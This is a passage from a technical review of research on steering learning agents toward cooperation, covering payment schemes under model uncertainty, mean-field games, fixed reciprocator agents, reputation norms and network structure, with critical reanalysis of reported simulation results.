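The no-regret assumption covers many learners but gives little information about how any of them will respond next. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that learners are Markovian, meaning that a learner's next policy depends only on the current policies and the current rewards, including payments. The payer knows the game but not the learners' update rule. It has a finite list of candidate rules, called the model class, and assumes that the true rule is on it. It can simulate every candidate any number of times but gets only one run of T steps with the real learners.

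The payer therefore needs a history-dependent strategy, which sets each payment according to all the policies and payments so far. Early responses reveal which rule the learners follow, and later payments can take account of that. The payer chooses the strategy that maximises the average, over all candidate rules, of

β × (value of the learners' final policies) − (total payments).

The weight β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the cost. Huang, Thoma and colleagues prove that no other strategy can improve the outcome or the cost under one rule without worsening one of them under some rule. They also bound how far the outcome can fall short of the best one under any rule, provided β is large enough and some strategy comes close enough to the target under every rule. The required β grows with the number of candidate rules, because a strategy can do well on average over many rules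 and still fail under one.

A payer that knows the learners' update rule can steer them to the target under fairly mild conditions. If the learners follow natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of an action by a larger factor the higher its reward, the payer can bring them as close to the target as it likes, given enough steps and a high enough cap on payments. This works from any starting point where every action has a nonzero probability. If the payer doesn't know the rule, it must also be able to identify it with high probability from the learners' responses and have enough steps left to steer them.

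In one experiment, two learners played a stag hunt for 500 steps. Their learning rates varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 (slow) or 1.0 (fast), and the payer didn't know which. The adaptive strategy kept updating the probability of each average, while the other two each assumed one average throughout. Success meant ending within 0.01 of the best outcome.

| Payer's strategy | Success, slow learners | Total paid, slow | Success, fast learners | Total paid, fast |
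|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adaptive | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Adapting saved about a quarter of the cost with fast learners, but it failed 13% of the time with slow ones, compared with 1% for the cautious strategy. A payer that cares mainly about reaching the target might reasonably prefer to overpay.

The guarantee covers only the learners' policies at the end of the run. In a prisoner's dilemma, the method could get the learners to cooperate by the last step, but they would drift back to defecting once the payments stopped.

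### Very large populations

Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, extend steering to mean-field games, which model a very large population of interchangeable agents. Each agent's reward depends on its own situation and action and on how the population is distributed over situations and actions. The payer can therefore work with that distribution instead of the huge number of possible combinations of individual actions.

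At first, the payer knows neither the agents' rewards nor how actions lead from one situation to the next. In each round it observes the distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent. It targets the most promising policy consistent with its data, sets payments that make following that policy worthwhile, and changes the target only when it has gathered substantially more data. The agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole run, or they could respond too slowly each time the target changes.

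If the agents have no rewards of their own and use a standard gradient method, the payer's average shortfall from the best outcome and the average payment per agent both shrink roughly as T^(−1/4). Neither bound depends on the number of agents, though the total payment grows with it. The result requires that the crowd affect only the agents' rewards, not how they move between situations.

When the agents have rewards of their own, the shortfall still vanishes, but the payments might not. Widmer and colleagues bound only the amount paid above a baseline. The baseline tops up the reward for every action to the highest possible reward, which leaves the agents indifferent between actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline is 5 − 4 = 1 per cooperator once everyone cooperates, which is the minimum needed. In the stag hunt, it is 4 − 4 = 0. But if the payer knew only that rewards never exceed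 10, the baseline would be 6 per hunter, although hunters need no payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines may cost less.

### Payers and learners outside these proofs

All these results involve a single payer that isn't a player in the game. A player who pays with its own money has other aims. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection earns each player 1/3. One player keeps defecting and offers the other slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate. The payer ends up with almost 1.67 and the cooperator with just over 1/3, so both gain even though only one cooperates. In auctions, the same kind of payment lets bidders collude at the seller's expense. The paper allows payments up to an arbitrarily high limit, so its results leave open what a player with little money could achieve.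 It also doesn't model how players learn which offers to make.

Several payers can also undo the effects of one another's payments. If one offers 1.5 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and another offers 1 for defecting, defection is again the better action. Since the 1980s, economists have studied cases where several employers share one agent, called common agency, as *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (2017) recounts. *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) extends this to several agents, who play a game that depends on all the payers' contracts together. In its model, payers and agents make their choices once and in advance, so there is no learning to steer.

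Learners may also exploit the payments. Suppose the payer in the stag hunt promises a lone hunter 7 instead of 1.5. Two players who take turns hunting alone then earn 7 and 2 alternately. Their average of 4.5 is more than the 4 each gets when they hunt together. No-regret learners would not keep taking turns, since each would earn still more by always hunting. Far-sighted partners might, and any promise above 6 makes taking turns more profitable than hunting together. The growing payments that Zhang, Farina and colleagues use in games with successive moves would increase this incentive for such partners.

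A far-sighted agent can also exploit a payer that has to learn, by distorting its behaviour now to get better terms later. Huang, Thoma and colleagues test a mild version of this problem with ten learners, some of which slow their learning when payments exceed a threshold. These learners follow a fixed rule and do not plan. The method identified nearly all the learners' types within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

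Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) do allow for planning in *Learning to Lead*. Their agent may misreport private information to mislead the payer. The payer responds by delaying, which makes an agent that discounts the future behave almost as if it cared only about the present. The proof covers one payer and one agent. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) also has a single follower, which sacrifices some immediate reward to bias the payer's estimates. The model limits how much the follower can manipulate. Neither model includes a population of learners that could coordinate their deception.

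## Simulations with fixed steering agents and reputations

Fixed reciprocators don't need a budget or a model of how the learners update, so they are easier to test than payments. Two simulation studies placed them among learning agents under stern judging. Anastassacos and colleagues found that cooperation jumps once reciprocators make up a fifth of the population. Orzan and colleagues built on that work but found that cooperation rises gradually, even in games where it wastes money. Later researchers have mostly studied whether learners need steering agents at all.

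### A jump at 20%

Anastassacos and colleagues used a population of ten agents. Each training episode consisted of 200 encounters between randomly matched agents, about 40 per agent. In each encounter, the two agents played a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. A central judge then gave both new labels under stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The learners chose a random action one time in ten.

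Without steering agents, these learners mostly defected. Anastassacos and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary models, which predict about 70% cooperation for ten agents with the same norm and payoffs.

In the main experiment, some of the ten agents were fixed reciprocators and the others learned for 50,000 episodes. Cooperation rose abruptly when two of the ten agents were reciprocators, the share at the c/b threshold. The same share was enough to raise cooperation in populations of other sizes.

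The study measures cooperation by the average reward of the whole population, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Each cooperative move adds b − c to the total, so this fraction equals the average cooperation rate of steering and learning agents together. The composition effect is small here, because in a large population of defectors a 20% share of reciprocators would produce an average of only about 11%. The learners' final rules, which Anastassacos and colleagues also examined, are direct evidence of induced cooperation. Alongside reciprocators, the learners came to follow the reciprocators' own rule, while without them unconditional defection was most common.

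As a control, they repeated the experiment with the norm that labels everybody bad, and the jump disappeared, so reciprocators need informative labels to produce it. But a reciprocator that sees only bad labels defects against everyone, which means the control amounts to adding defectors to the population. It doesn't test how learners under stern judging would respond to unconditional cooperators.

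### Introspective rewards

A fifth of the population may be more than a designer can supply, so Anastassacos and colleagues also tried changing the learners' rewards. With introspective rewards, an agent receives a mix of two payoffs:

R = αU + (1 − α)S

Here U is the agent's payoff from the real encounter, and S is the payoff it would get against a copy of itself with the same reputation. This imagined encounter doesn't change anyone's reputation.

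The paper defines α in two opposite ways. In the formula, α is the weight of the real payoff, so α = 1 means no introspection. In the text, Anastassacos and colleagues call α the level of introspection and report that at α = 1 introspection drowns out the signal from the game, leaving cooperation near 50%. Learners without introspection cooperated far less than that at this ratio, so the results appear to use the text's definition, under which α = 0.6 means that 60% of the reward comes from the imagined encounter.

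A short calculation shows how strong this intervention is. Let w be the weight of the imagined encounter, and suppose the copy makes the same move as the agent. Cooperating then costs c in the real encounter and earns b − c in the imagined one, so compared with defecting it changes the reward by

−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c.

Cooperation therefore earns more than defection once w exceeds c/b, which is 20% in this game, even without reputations or steering agents. The share of reciprocators has the same threshold because the agent is rewarded as if it met its own copy with probability w. Setting α to 0.6 makes w either 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which sense of α is right, and both values are well above the threshold.

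Even so, introspection alone produced at most 75% cooperation, because stern judging stays the same norm if "good" and "bad" are swapped. An agent that helps only partners with a bad label always gets a bad label itself, as do others that follow this rule, so they all help one another. Anastassacos and colleagues found that their learners sometimes split into two groups, one helping the good and the other helping the bad. In a large population with an even split, half of all moves would be defections against the other group.

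A few fixed reciprocators can determine which label attracts help. With a 5% share of reciprocators and α = 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90%. This is about the maximum possible, since cooperation would average only about 91% even if every learner adopted the reciprocators' rule. One learner move in twenty is a mistake due to exploration, and each mistake also gives the learner a bad label, so it loses help in its next encounter. The result must come from a population of at least twenty, since 5% of any smaller population is less than one agent.

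This approach needs fewer steering agents, but the designer has to control how every learner is rewarded. At these weights, the learners would have reason to cooperate even without steering agents. The 20% result is therefore a better indication of what fixed agents can do among learners that keep their own selfish rewards.

### When learners also assign the reputations

Both results rely on a central judge. In a further experiment, a randomly chosen member of the population judged each encounter, so the learners had to learn to judge as well as play, although judging earned them nothing directly. Without help, they learned to defect. A 50% share of steering agents brought cooperation among the learners to only 30%, and adding introspection at α = 0.6 raised it to 80%.

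The weak effect of steering agents makes sense if they judge by stern judging while the learners' judgments ignore what the judged agent did. Suppose steering agents make up a share s of a large population. A learner's good deed then improves its label only if a steering agent judges it, which happens with probability s. The better label earns b only if the next partner is also a steering agent, again with probability s. Cooperating with a good partner pays when

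s²b > c,

so with b/c = 5 the threshold rises from 20% to about 45%. At a share of 50%, the expected return is 1.25 for a cost of 1, a gain that a learner could easily miss among rewards ranging from −1 to 5.

When the combination worked, the learners settled on scoring rather than stern judging about three quarters of the time, and helped only partners with a good label. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also have agents learn to assign reputations. Their method uses these reputations to rescale the agents' rewards, so it too changes what the learners try to maximise.

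### Steering when cooperation may be wasteful

Reciprocators that promote cooperation are useful only when cooperation is worthwhile, which was not always the case in the public goods games Orzan and colleagues used to test them. In each training round, or epoch, two agents from a pool of ten played the same game together 200 times. Each had four coins to contribute or keep, and the multiplication factor f could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. The learners were deep Q-learners, which replace the Q-table with a small neural network that can respond to any value of f.

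The study reports cooperation at four values of f. At 0.5, two contributors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4, so contributing is wasteful. At 1, contributing moves coins between the players without changing the total. At 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3.5, contributing is the better move even for a selfish player.

In the main experiments, the players saw f with random noise of standard deviation 2. When the true f was 0.5 or 1.5, the value they saw was on the wrong side of 1 in 40% of observations. Steering agents saw f with the same noise, and contributed if the value they saw was at least 1 and their partner had a good label. The judge knew the true f and left labels unchanged when it was below 1.

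Noise alone did great damage. Without reputations, it cut cooperation from 0.78 to 0.16 at f = 1.5 and from 0.98 to 0.40 at f = 3.5. With reputations and noise, average cooperation depended on the share of steering agents as follows:

| f | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
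| 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Orzan and colleagues report that a 30% share of steering agents is enough to raise cooperation significantly at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5, but they compare against learners without reputations. At f = 1.5, reputations alone raise cooperation from 0.16 to 0.33, and the steering agents add only another 0.08. Given the spread across the 20 runs, that addition has a p-value of roughly 0.03, well above the 0.0001 threshold that Orzan and colleagues use elsewhere. The rise to 0.64 at a 50% share is much too large to be chance.

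At f = 3.5, cooperation falls from 0.65 to 0.55 when 30% of the agents are steering agents. The fall also misses the strict criterion, with a p-value of about 0.005, but the steering agents' refusals to contribute may explain it. They refuse when their partner has a bad label, even in a game where contributing would benefit them too, which lowers the average while many learners still have bad labels.

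The row for f = 0.5 shows over-steering, with wasteful cooperation rising from 0.22 to 0.45. Steering agents contribute whenever noise makes the game look worthwhile. Learners have the same trouble telling the games apart, so what they learn in games where cooperation is worthwhile carries over to games where it isn't.

The cost of over-steering depends on which games are common. If the table gives the cooperation rate of everyone who plays, the average payoff per player is 4 + 4(f − 1) × cooperation. Raising the share of steering agents from zero to 90% then lowers the average payoff by 0.46 coins at f = 0.5, but raises it by 1.3 at f = 1.5 and by 3.5 at f = 3.5. A share of 30% lowers it by 0.14 coins at f = 0.5, raises it by 0.16 at f = 1.5 and lowers it by 1 at f = 3.5. If the four games were equally common, a small group of steering agents would leave the population worse off than none.

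Introspective rewards correct much of the wasteful cooperation. In this study the imagined encounter had a weight of 90% and used the f that the agent saw. Two copies of the agent get 4f coins each if both contribute and 4 each if both keep their coins. Contributing therefore earns more in the imagined encounter exactly when the observed f is above 1, which is also when it benefits the group. The 10% weight on the real game raises this threshold only to about 1.05. With these rewards and a 90% share of steering agents, cooperation at f = 0.5 fell from 0.45 to 0.13. However, cooperation in the dilemma at f = 1.5 also fell, from 0.98 to 0.81, and varied widely between runs.

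### Whose moves the averages count

Orzan and colleagues describe their measure as the average cooperation of the "active agents", meaning the two players drawn from the whole pool. It should therefore include the steering agents' own moves, but the figures for pools with 90% steering agents can't be such averages. At f = 1.5, a steering agent sees an f of at least 1 only 60% of the time, so it cannot contribute more often than that. Nine steering agents and one learner could then average at most 0.64, even if the learner always contributed, but the table reports 0.98.

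If the agents saw the true f when their cooperation was measured, steering agents would never contribute at f = 0.5, and an average over all ten agents could not exceed 0.10, yet the table reports 0.45. The numbers could fit if the agents saw the true f and the measurement counted only learners, or only pairs that included a learner. Orzan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy in the paper or its supplement.

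Under any of these readings, the steering agents induced cooperation at a 90% share. Even if they always contributed and all their moves counted, an average of 0.98 would require the learner to contribute at least 80% of the time, compared with 33% for learners without steering agents at f = 1.5. At shares of 50% and 70%, the same calculation gives minimum rates of only 28% and 20% among the learners, no higher than the rate without steering agents. Judging how much cooperation the steering agents induced at those shares therefore requires knowing how the averages were calculated.

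### Why one study finds a jump and the other a slope

In the prisoner's dilemma of Anastassacos and colleagues, every learner faces the same cost and benefit, so a good label becomes worth its cost for all of them at the same share of reciprocators.

In the noisy public goods games, a learner's incentive to contribute depends on the f it observes. The true f averages 2 in training, and the noise is so large that an observation should move a player's estimate only about a sixth of the way from 2 towards the observed value. A player that sees 0.5 should still expect f to be about 1.8. With two players, a contributor breaks even at f = 2, so a learner is always close to indifferent, with a slight incentive to contribute when it sees a high f and a slight incentive not to when it sees a low one. As steering agents make a good label more valuable, contributing should become worthwhile at lower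 and lower observed values, so contributions would rise gradually. They would rise in all four games, because the learners can barely tell the games apart.

The studies also match agents differently. Anastassacos and colleagues rematch their agents after every encounter, so each learner meets a mixture of reciprocators and other learners. In the public goods study, a pair stays together for 200 rounds, so a learner paired with a steering agent faces a reciprocator throughout. Adding steering agents creates more of these pairings, but the learner's benefit from cooperating within one doesn't depend on how many steering agents are in the pool.

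Cooperation may appear to rise gradually partly because the tested shares are widely spaced. The one-shot threshold for f = 1.5 is c/b = 1/3, which lies between the tested shares of 30% and 50%. Average cooperation rises from 0.41 to 0.64 between those two shares, and a sharper rise could occur somewhere in between.

Long pairings may also explain why Q-learners cooperated at f = 1.5 without steering agents when there was no noise. Orzan and colleagues' explanation, the smaller payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, is doubtful. Their benefit is only three times the cost, compared with five times in the earlier study, so cooperation should have been harder to reach in one-off encounters. Geng and colleagues prove that in repeated play, two Q-learners who remember the last round can sustain cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after both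 players made the same move and defects otherwise. The condition is γ > c/(b − c), which is γ > 0.5 at f = 1.5, and Orzan and colleagues used γ = 0.99. Their learners don't see the last round directly, but the partner's label carries some information about it.

The deep Q-learners, by contrast, reached 0.78 at f = 1.5 even without reputations. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the network may not converge to the equilibrium, or that it may have applied what it learned in the more numerous cooperative games to the dilemma.

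### What the learner can see

Anastassacos and colleagues leave it unclear whether their learners could see their own labels. A Q-learner needs this information to learn that a good label brings later benefits. Orzan and colleagues' learners see only the observed f and their partner's label. If neither group of learners could see their own labels, the usual theory implies that neither should have learned stable cooperation.

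The update schedule may explain this. In both studies, the Q-learners kept the same policy for 200 encounters before updating their tables. Those in the public goods study explored only 1% of the time. Nearly all their data on contributing came from sessions in which they contributed throughout and so kept a good label. Most of their data on defecting came from sessions of steady defection, in which a reciprocating partner would have stopped helping. They may therefore have compared the payoffs of steady contribution and steady defection, rather than those of a single contribution and a single defection. If so, their cooperation depended on rare exploration, and learners that explored more often would have seen no punishment for a single defection in their data.

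This matters for steering because the designer usually doesn't choose what the learners observe or how they update. Even when the share of reciprocators is above the threshold, the learners may have no way to notice that a good label leads to higher rewards.

### Learners that reach cooperation by themselves

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results that challenge the earlier pessimism about learners without steering agents. In a population of 500, Q-learners that saw both their own label and their opponent's learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing. They learned to defect under scoring, shunning or a norm that labels everybody bad.

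Reciprocation and defection competed at first, but once enough learners reciprocated, the rest quickly followed. Reaching this tipping point took fewer reciprocators under stern judging than under simple standing. Learners that happen to reciprocate early can evidently promote cooperation as steering agents do.

Whether agents learn to cooperate in time depends on their learning algorithm. Chiva Gil compared four versions of the learning rule under stern judging, with benefits from two to eight times the cost, and found large differences. Cooperation emerged more readily when updates were random rather than averaged over many encounters, and when an action's learning rate depended on how often the agent used it. The 20% share that Anastassacos and colleagues found is therefore specific to their learners as well as to the payoffs. In Geng and colleagues' study, Q-learners that started as defectors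 could reach the cooperative strategy under every norm in the leading eight.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, solve the problem of delayed benefits in another way. Their 50 learners don't see their own labels. When a learner receives help, it credits the benefit to the last action it took as a donor. This builds the link between reputation and reward into the learning rule, but the learner still has to find out which actions bring help. With a benefit ten times the cost, these learners cooperated under stern judging nearly as much as the stability analysis predicts.

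Smit and Santos gave some agents starting Q-values that favoured reciprocation and then let them learn like the others. Unlike fixed steering agents, these agents could switch to defection. At lower ratios, cooperation was still more likely when more agents started as reciprocators. This supports the idea that reciprocators may only be needed at the beginning, though the experiment doesn't show what happens when a designer removes fixed agents from a trained population.

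Abrupt changes can also occur when reputation alters what learners value. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The better the neighbours' reputations, the more weight a learner put on their payoffs instead of its own. The population reached full cooperation when the benefit was at least about 3.4 times the cost. Just below that ratio, some runs ended in about 80% cooperation and others in universal defection, depending on random starting conditions. The model has no steering agents, but a few might decide the result when both outcomes are possible.

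None of these later studies repeats the original test by varying the share of fixed reciprocators among selfish learners, but *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) tests the extreme case, a single learner in a population where everyone else follows a fixed norm such as stern judging. The learner chooses how much to donate to each partner and sends a signal that affects the partner's reputation. Three standard learning methods for continuous choices and the method of Ren and colleagues all failed in every setting that required the learner to treat partners differently. The learners ended up acting the same way whatever the partner's reputation.

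Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how indirectly actions are rewarded, since another agent must first judge the action and a later partner must then decide whether to help. In their method, the learner models how others judge and donate from public observations alone. It then calculates how a small change in its behaviour would alter its reputation and the help it receives later. This learner earned 99% of what full cooperation would bring. The learners that failed were already surrounded by agents that reward a good reputation, so a larger share of steering agents could not have helped them.

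## Simulations that vary where steering agents sit and which game is played

The 20% share that Anastassacos and colleagues found applies to agents that meet at random. When agents interact only with a few fixed neighbours, as many do, a steering agent's effect depends on which agents it neighbours. It also depends on the game, since one well-placed agent is enough in some games and a whole group of cooperative agents fails in others.

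### One prosocial agent among five

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their prosocial agents, which value a partner's payoff as much as their own, in stag hunts with five players. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. Two hunters earned 2 each, and a gatherer earned 1 whatever its partner did. A lone hunter earned g, which the researchers varied to make hunting more or less risky. Unlike fixed steering agents, the prosocial agents were also learning, so they could give up hunting.

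In the star network, four agents were linked only to a fifth agent at the centre. Making that central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group ended up hunting. In a fully connected group, where every agent played every other agent, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even many did not reliably help.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula for when an agent prefers to hunt helps to explain the difference. With these payoffs, a selfish agent prefers hunting if the fraction of its neighbours that hunt exceeds (1 − g)/(2 − g), and a prosocial agent needs only half that fraction. Suppose a lone hunter loses half a point (g = −0.5), so the thresholds are 60% and 30%, and everyone starts out hunting half the time. Five selfish agents then all learn to gather. If the agent at the centre of a star is prosocial, it learns to hunt, and because the other four have no other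 neighbour, they soon face a hunter in almost every game. In the fully connected group, the prosocial agent is only one of each selfish agent's four neighbours, so the selfish agents learn to gather, and the prosocial agent then stops hunting too.

Higher risk makes the group harder to steer toward hunting. At g = −3, a selfish agent hunts only if more than 80% of its neighbours do, which with four neighbours means all of them. Three prosocial agents that always hunted would therefore give two selfish gatherers no reason to change.

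### Games in which prosocial agents fail

Five players also played a weakest-link game, in which each chose an effort level from 0 to 5, lost one point per unit of effort, and received A times the lowest effort anyone chose. The best outcome is for everyone to choose 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that the players coordinated poorly on it even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

Coordinating on high effort is hard because one low choice cancels everyone else's effort. A player that raises its effort from 2 to 3 raises the group's minimum only if all four others have chosen at least 3. If they choose at random, the probability of that is 1/16, so a selfish player gains only if A exceeds 16. A prosocial player in this experiment gave equal weight to its own reward and the group's average reward. Each unit of effort then reduces its perceived reward by 0.6 instead of 1, so A still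 has to exceed 9.6.

Whether a steering agent helps also depends on how easily learners find the cooperative outcome by chance. In the grid game Harvest, two agents can pick young plants for 1 point or wait for them to mature, when picking one gives both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped because agents moving at random often reach mature plants, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait.

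One prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. Both agents earned 5 points if they reached the stag together, but an agent that reached it alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearer agent, so during early exploration that agent tended to meet it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to stay away from the stag.

### Tit-for-tat players on a lattice

In a prisoner's dilemma, a steering agent has to respond to defection. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with players that follow a form of tit-for-tat. The 10,000 agents occupied a 100 by 100 square lattice, and each played a donation game with its four nearest neighbours. The game had a cost of c = 0.1 and a benefit of b = 1.1, which makes the dilemma mild because the benefit is eleven times the cost.

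In each round, a tit-for-tat player picked one neighbour at random, copied that neighbour's last move and played it against all four neighbours. The Q-learners could see their own last move and how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Sheng and colleagues placed the two types at random and obtained these averages for the whole population:

| Share of tit-for-tat players | Average cooperation |
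|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% to just under 100% | nearly 1 |
| 100% | about 0.5 |

The composition effect cannot explain all of the rise. When half the players are tit-for-tat, the learners must cooperate at least 72% of the time to produce an average cooperation rate of 86%, even if the tit-for-tat players always cooperate. On their own, the learners cooperate 29% of the time.

Sheng and colleagues also sorted the learners by their number of tit-for-tat neighbours. Learners with none preferred to defect in every situation. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred to cooperate whatever their neighbours had just done.

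The payoffs explain this pattern. Cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 0.1 with each neighbour, or 0.4 per round. Each tit-for-tat neighbour copies the learner's move with probability one quarter, so its response adds 1.1/4 on average, or about 0.25 after discounting by 0.9. Two such neighbours add about 0.5, which is enough to offset the 0.4 loss, but one is not. This calculation counts only the first response, but tit-for-tat players also copy one another, which may be why even one of them has some effect.

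With random placement, 69% of learners have at least two tit-for-tat neighbours at a share of 50%, and 97% do at a share of 80%. A designer who could choose the positions could give every learner exactly two at a share of only one third, by filling every third diagonal of the lattice with tit-for-tat players. Random placement at that share gives two or more to only 41% of learners. Sheng and colleagues did not test such a pattern, and it might work less well than we would expect from the neighbour counts, because it separates the tit-for-tat players from one another.

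Sheng and colleagues call the Q-learners, not the tit-for-tat players, the catalyst. Tit-for-tat players alone only copy each other's moves, so their cooperation stays near its starting level of one half. A Q-learner among them learns that cooperating earns more reward, because they copy its cooperation. Other tit-for-tat players then copy theirs, so very few Q-learners are enough to bring such a population close to full cooperation.

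Cooperation remains weakest where Q-learners neighbour one another. In one variant, each agent chose at random in every round whether to follow tit-for-tat or its Q-table, so no two agents faced each other as Q-learners for long. Cooperation then exceeded 0.8 over a wide range of mixtures of the two.

These results depend on a low cost of cooperating. Sheng and colleagues found that cooperation fell steadily as the dilemma became stronger. Anastassacos and colleagues used a benefit-to-cost ratio of five, at which a learner would need four tit-for-tat neighbours instead of two, by the calculation above.

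### How much a steering agent should demand

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, used the same lattice and payoffs, but their fixed agents followed a threshold rule instead of tit-for-tat. These agents cooperated only if at least a given number of their four neighbours had just cooperated, so a threshold of zero made them unconditional cooperators. The Q-learners saw slightly different information from those of Sheng and colleagues and reached 0.47 on their own.

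| Neighbours that must cooperate | Average cooperation as the share of fixed agents rises | The Q-learners' own cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Rises | Below its level without fixed agents, and falling |
| 2 | Rises | Rises at first, falls above a share of about 40% |
| 3 | Peaks at a share of about 30%, then falls | Rises at first, then falls |

In the first row, the undemanding agents raise average cooperation through their own cooperation, while the learners around them learn to exploit it and cooperate less. Something similar happened in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, where ordinary players in the snowdrift game cooperated less as the share of zealots grew.

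At a threshold of three, the learners cooperated a lot to keep the fixed agents cooperating. This stopped working when fixed agents became too common, because many were then neighbours and responded to each other's defections. At a threshold of four, adding fixed agents only lowered average cooperation. The best threshold is therefore one that learners can meet but wouldn't meet without an incentive.

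The benefit also disappeared here when the dilemma was stronger. Zhao and colleagues found that with a threshold of three and a cost above about 0.18, everybody defected regardless of the share of fixed agents.

### A learner at the hub of a gossip network

A steering agent can influence agents it has never met if the population shares opinions. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method by which an agent learns how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. The agent learns from the game's rewards alone, without a given reputation norm.

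Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine conditional defectors in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. Any two agents could meet, but only agents linked in a network exchanged ratings. The network was scale-free, meaning that a few hubs had many links and most agents had few, and the COOPER agent was placed at a hub.

Ratings ran from −1 to 1 and started at 0. A conditional defector raised its rating of a partner by 0.25 after the partner cooperated and lowered it by 0.25 after the partner defected. It cooperated only with partners it rated above 0.5, so a population of only these agents ended in defection.

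Without gossip, COOPER would have to cooperate three times with the same partner before that partner reciprocated, and any two agents met only about five times per episode. Gossip shortens this wait because each conditional defector adds the average of the latest changes in its neighbours' ratings to its own ratings, so an agent with two neighbours adopts half of any change in the hub's ratings. As COOPER's good reputation spreads this way, more agents begin to cooperate with it. COOPER then rates those agents more highly and passes the ratings on to its many neighbours, so the conditional defectors also begin to cooperate with one another.

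Song and colleagues ran the same test with four other learners: a standard reinforcement learning method and versions of the methods of Ren, of Smit and Santos, and of Anastassacos. All received the same observations as COOPER, but COOPER earned more than any of them, and the group around it earned more than the groups around the others. An agent therefore gains little from a hub position unless it learns to invest in its reputation.

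The experiment is weaker evidence about the position itself, because Song and colleagues do not compare the hub with the edge of the network. They also do not test an agent that always cooperates, which would earn good ratings too and might start the same cascade. The nine other agents follow a fixed rule that already makes them willing to cooperate, so the result does not show that one agent at a hub could change what selfish learners learn. Some direct evidence for hubs comes from language-model agents in *NetworkGames* (2025), where giving the best-connected agents prosocial personalities raised mutual cooperation from about 40% to nearly 70%.

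When every agent learned with COOPER, cooperation fell as the population grew. After the same number of training steps on scale-free networks, it was 0.73 with ten agents, 0.40 with thirty and 0.34 with sixty. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels too slowly in the larger networks, where the average distance between two agents rises from about 1.6 links to about 3. Cooperation among ten agents also fell, to 0.47, when they could manipulate the ratings they passed on as gossip.

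### Network shape without steering agents

Short distances have the opposite effect when the links determine who plays whom. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) simulates 32 deep Q-learners, with no steering agents, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. The benefit was five times the cost. Across 300 networks of three types, mutual defection was more common where agents had more neighbours or where the average path between two agents was shorter.

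In scale-free networks, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of encounters when the average path was longer than 3 links, but it exceeded 80% in many networks with an average path shorter than 2.5. Purely random networks mostly ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of a link between any two agents was above 20%.

Son and colleagues offer two explanations. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent several times in a row, which weakens the connection between its own cooperation and what it receives later. Defection also reaches everyone in fewer steps when paths are short. Their small-world networks help to separate the two causes, because they all had the same number of links and differed only in how many led to distant agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path was longer than 3.5 links and rose above 90% in some networks where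 the average path was shorter than 3.

A control run without steering agents has to use the same network, because learners on a sparse network may cooperate without help. A sparse network should also make each steering agent more influential. A steering agent accounts for a quarter of a neighbour's encounters when that neighbour has four links, but only about 3% in a fully connected group of 32.

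Cooperation on very sparse networks can also be an artefact. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learners on a lattice cooperated more as the number of empty sites grew. But when 10% of sites are occupied, about two thirds of the agents have no neighbour. Their actions don't affect their reward, so they choose at random, and half of those choices count as cooperation.

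### Slow learners in the role of reciprocators

In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, every agent plays every other agent, so position cannot matter, and no agent is assigned to steer. But slow learners acted as reciprocators for a while, which is why learning rates ranging from 0.01 to 0.39 led to cooperation, while equal rates of 0.2 led to defection.

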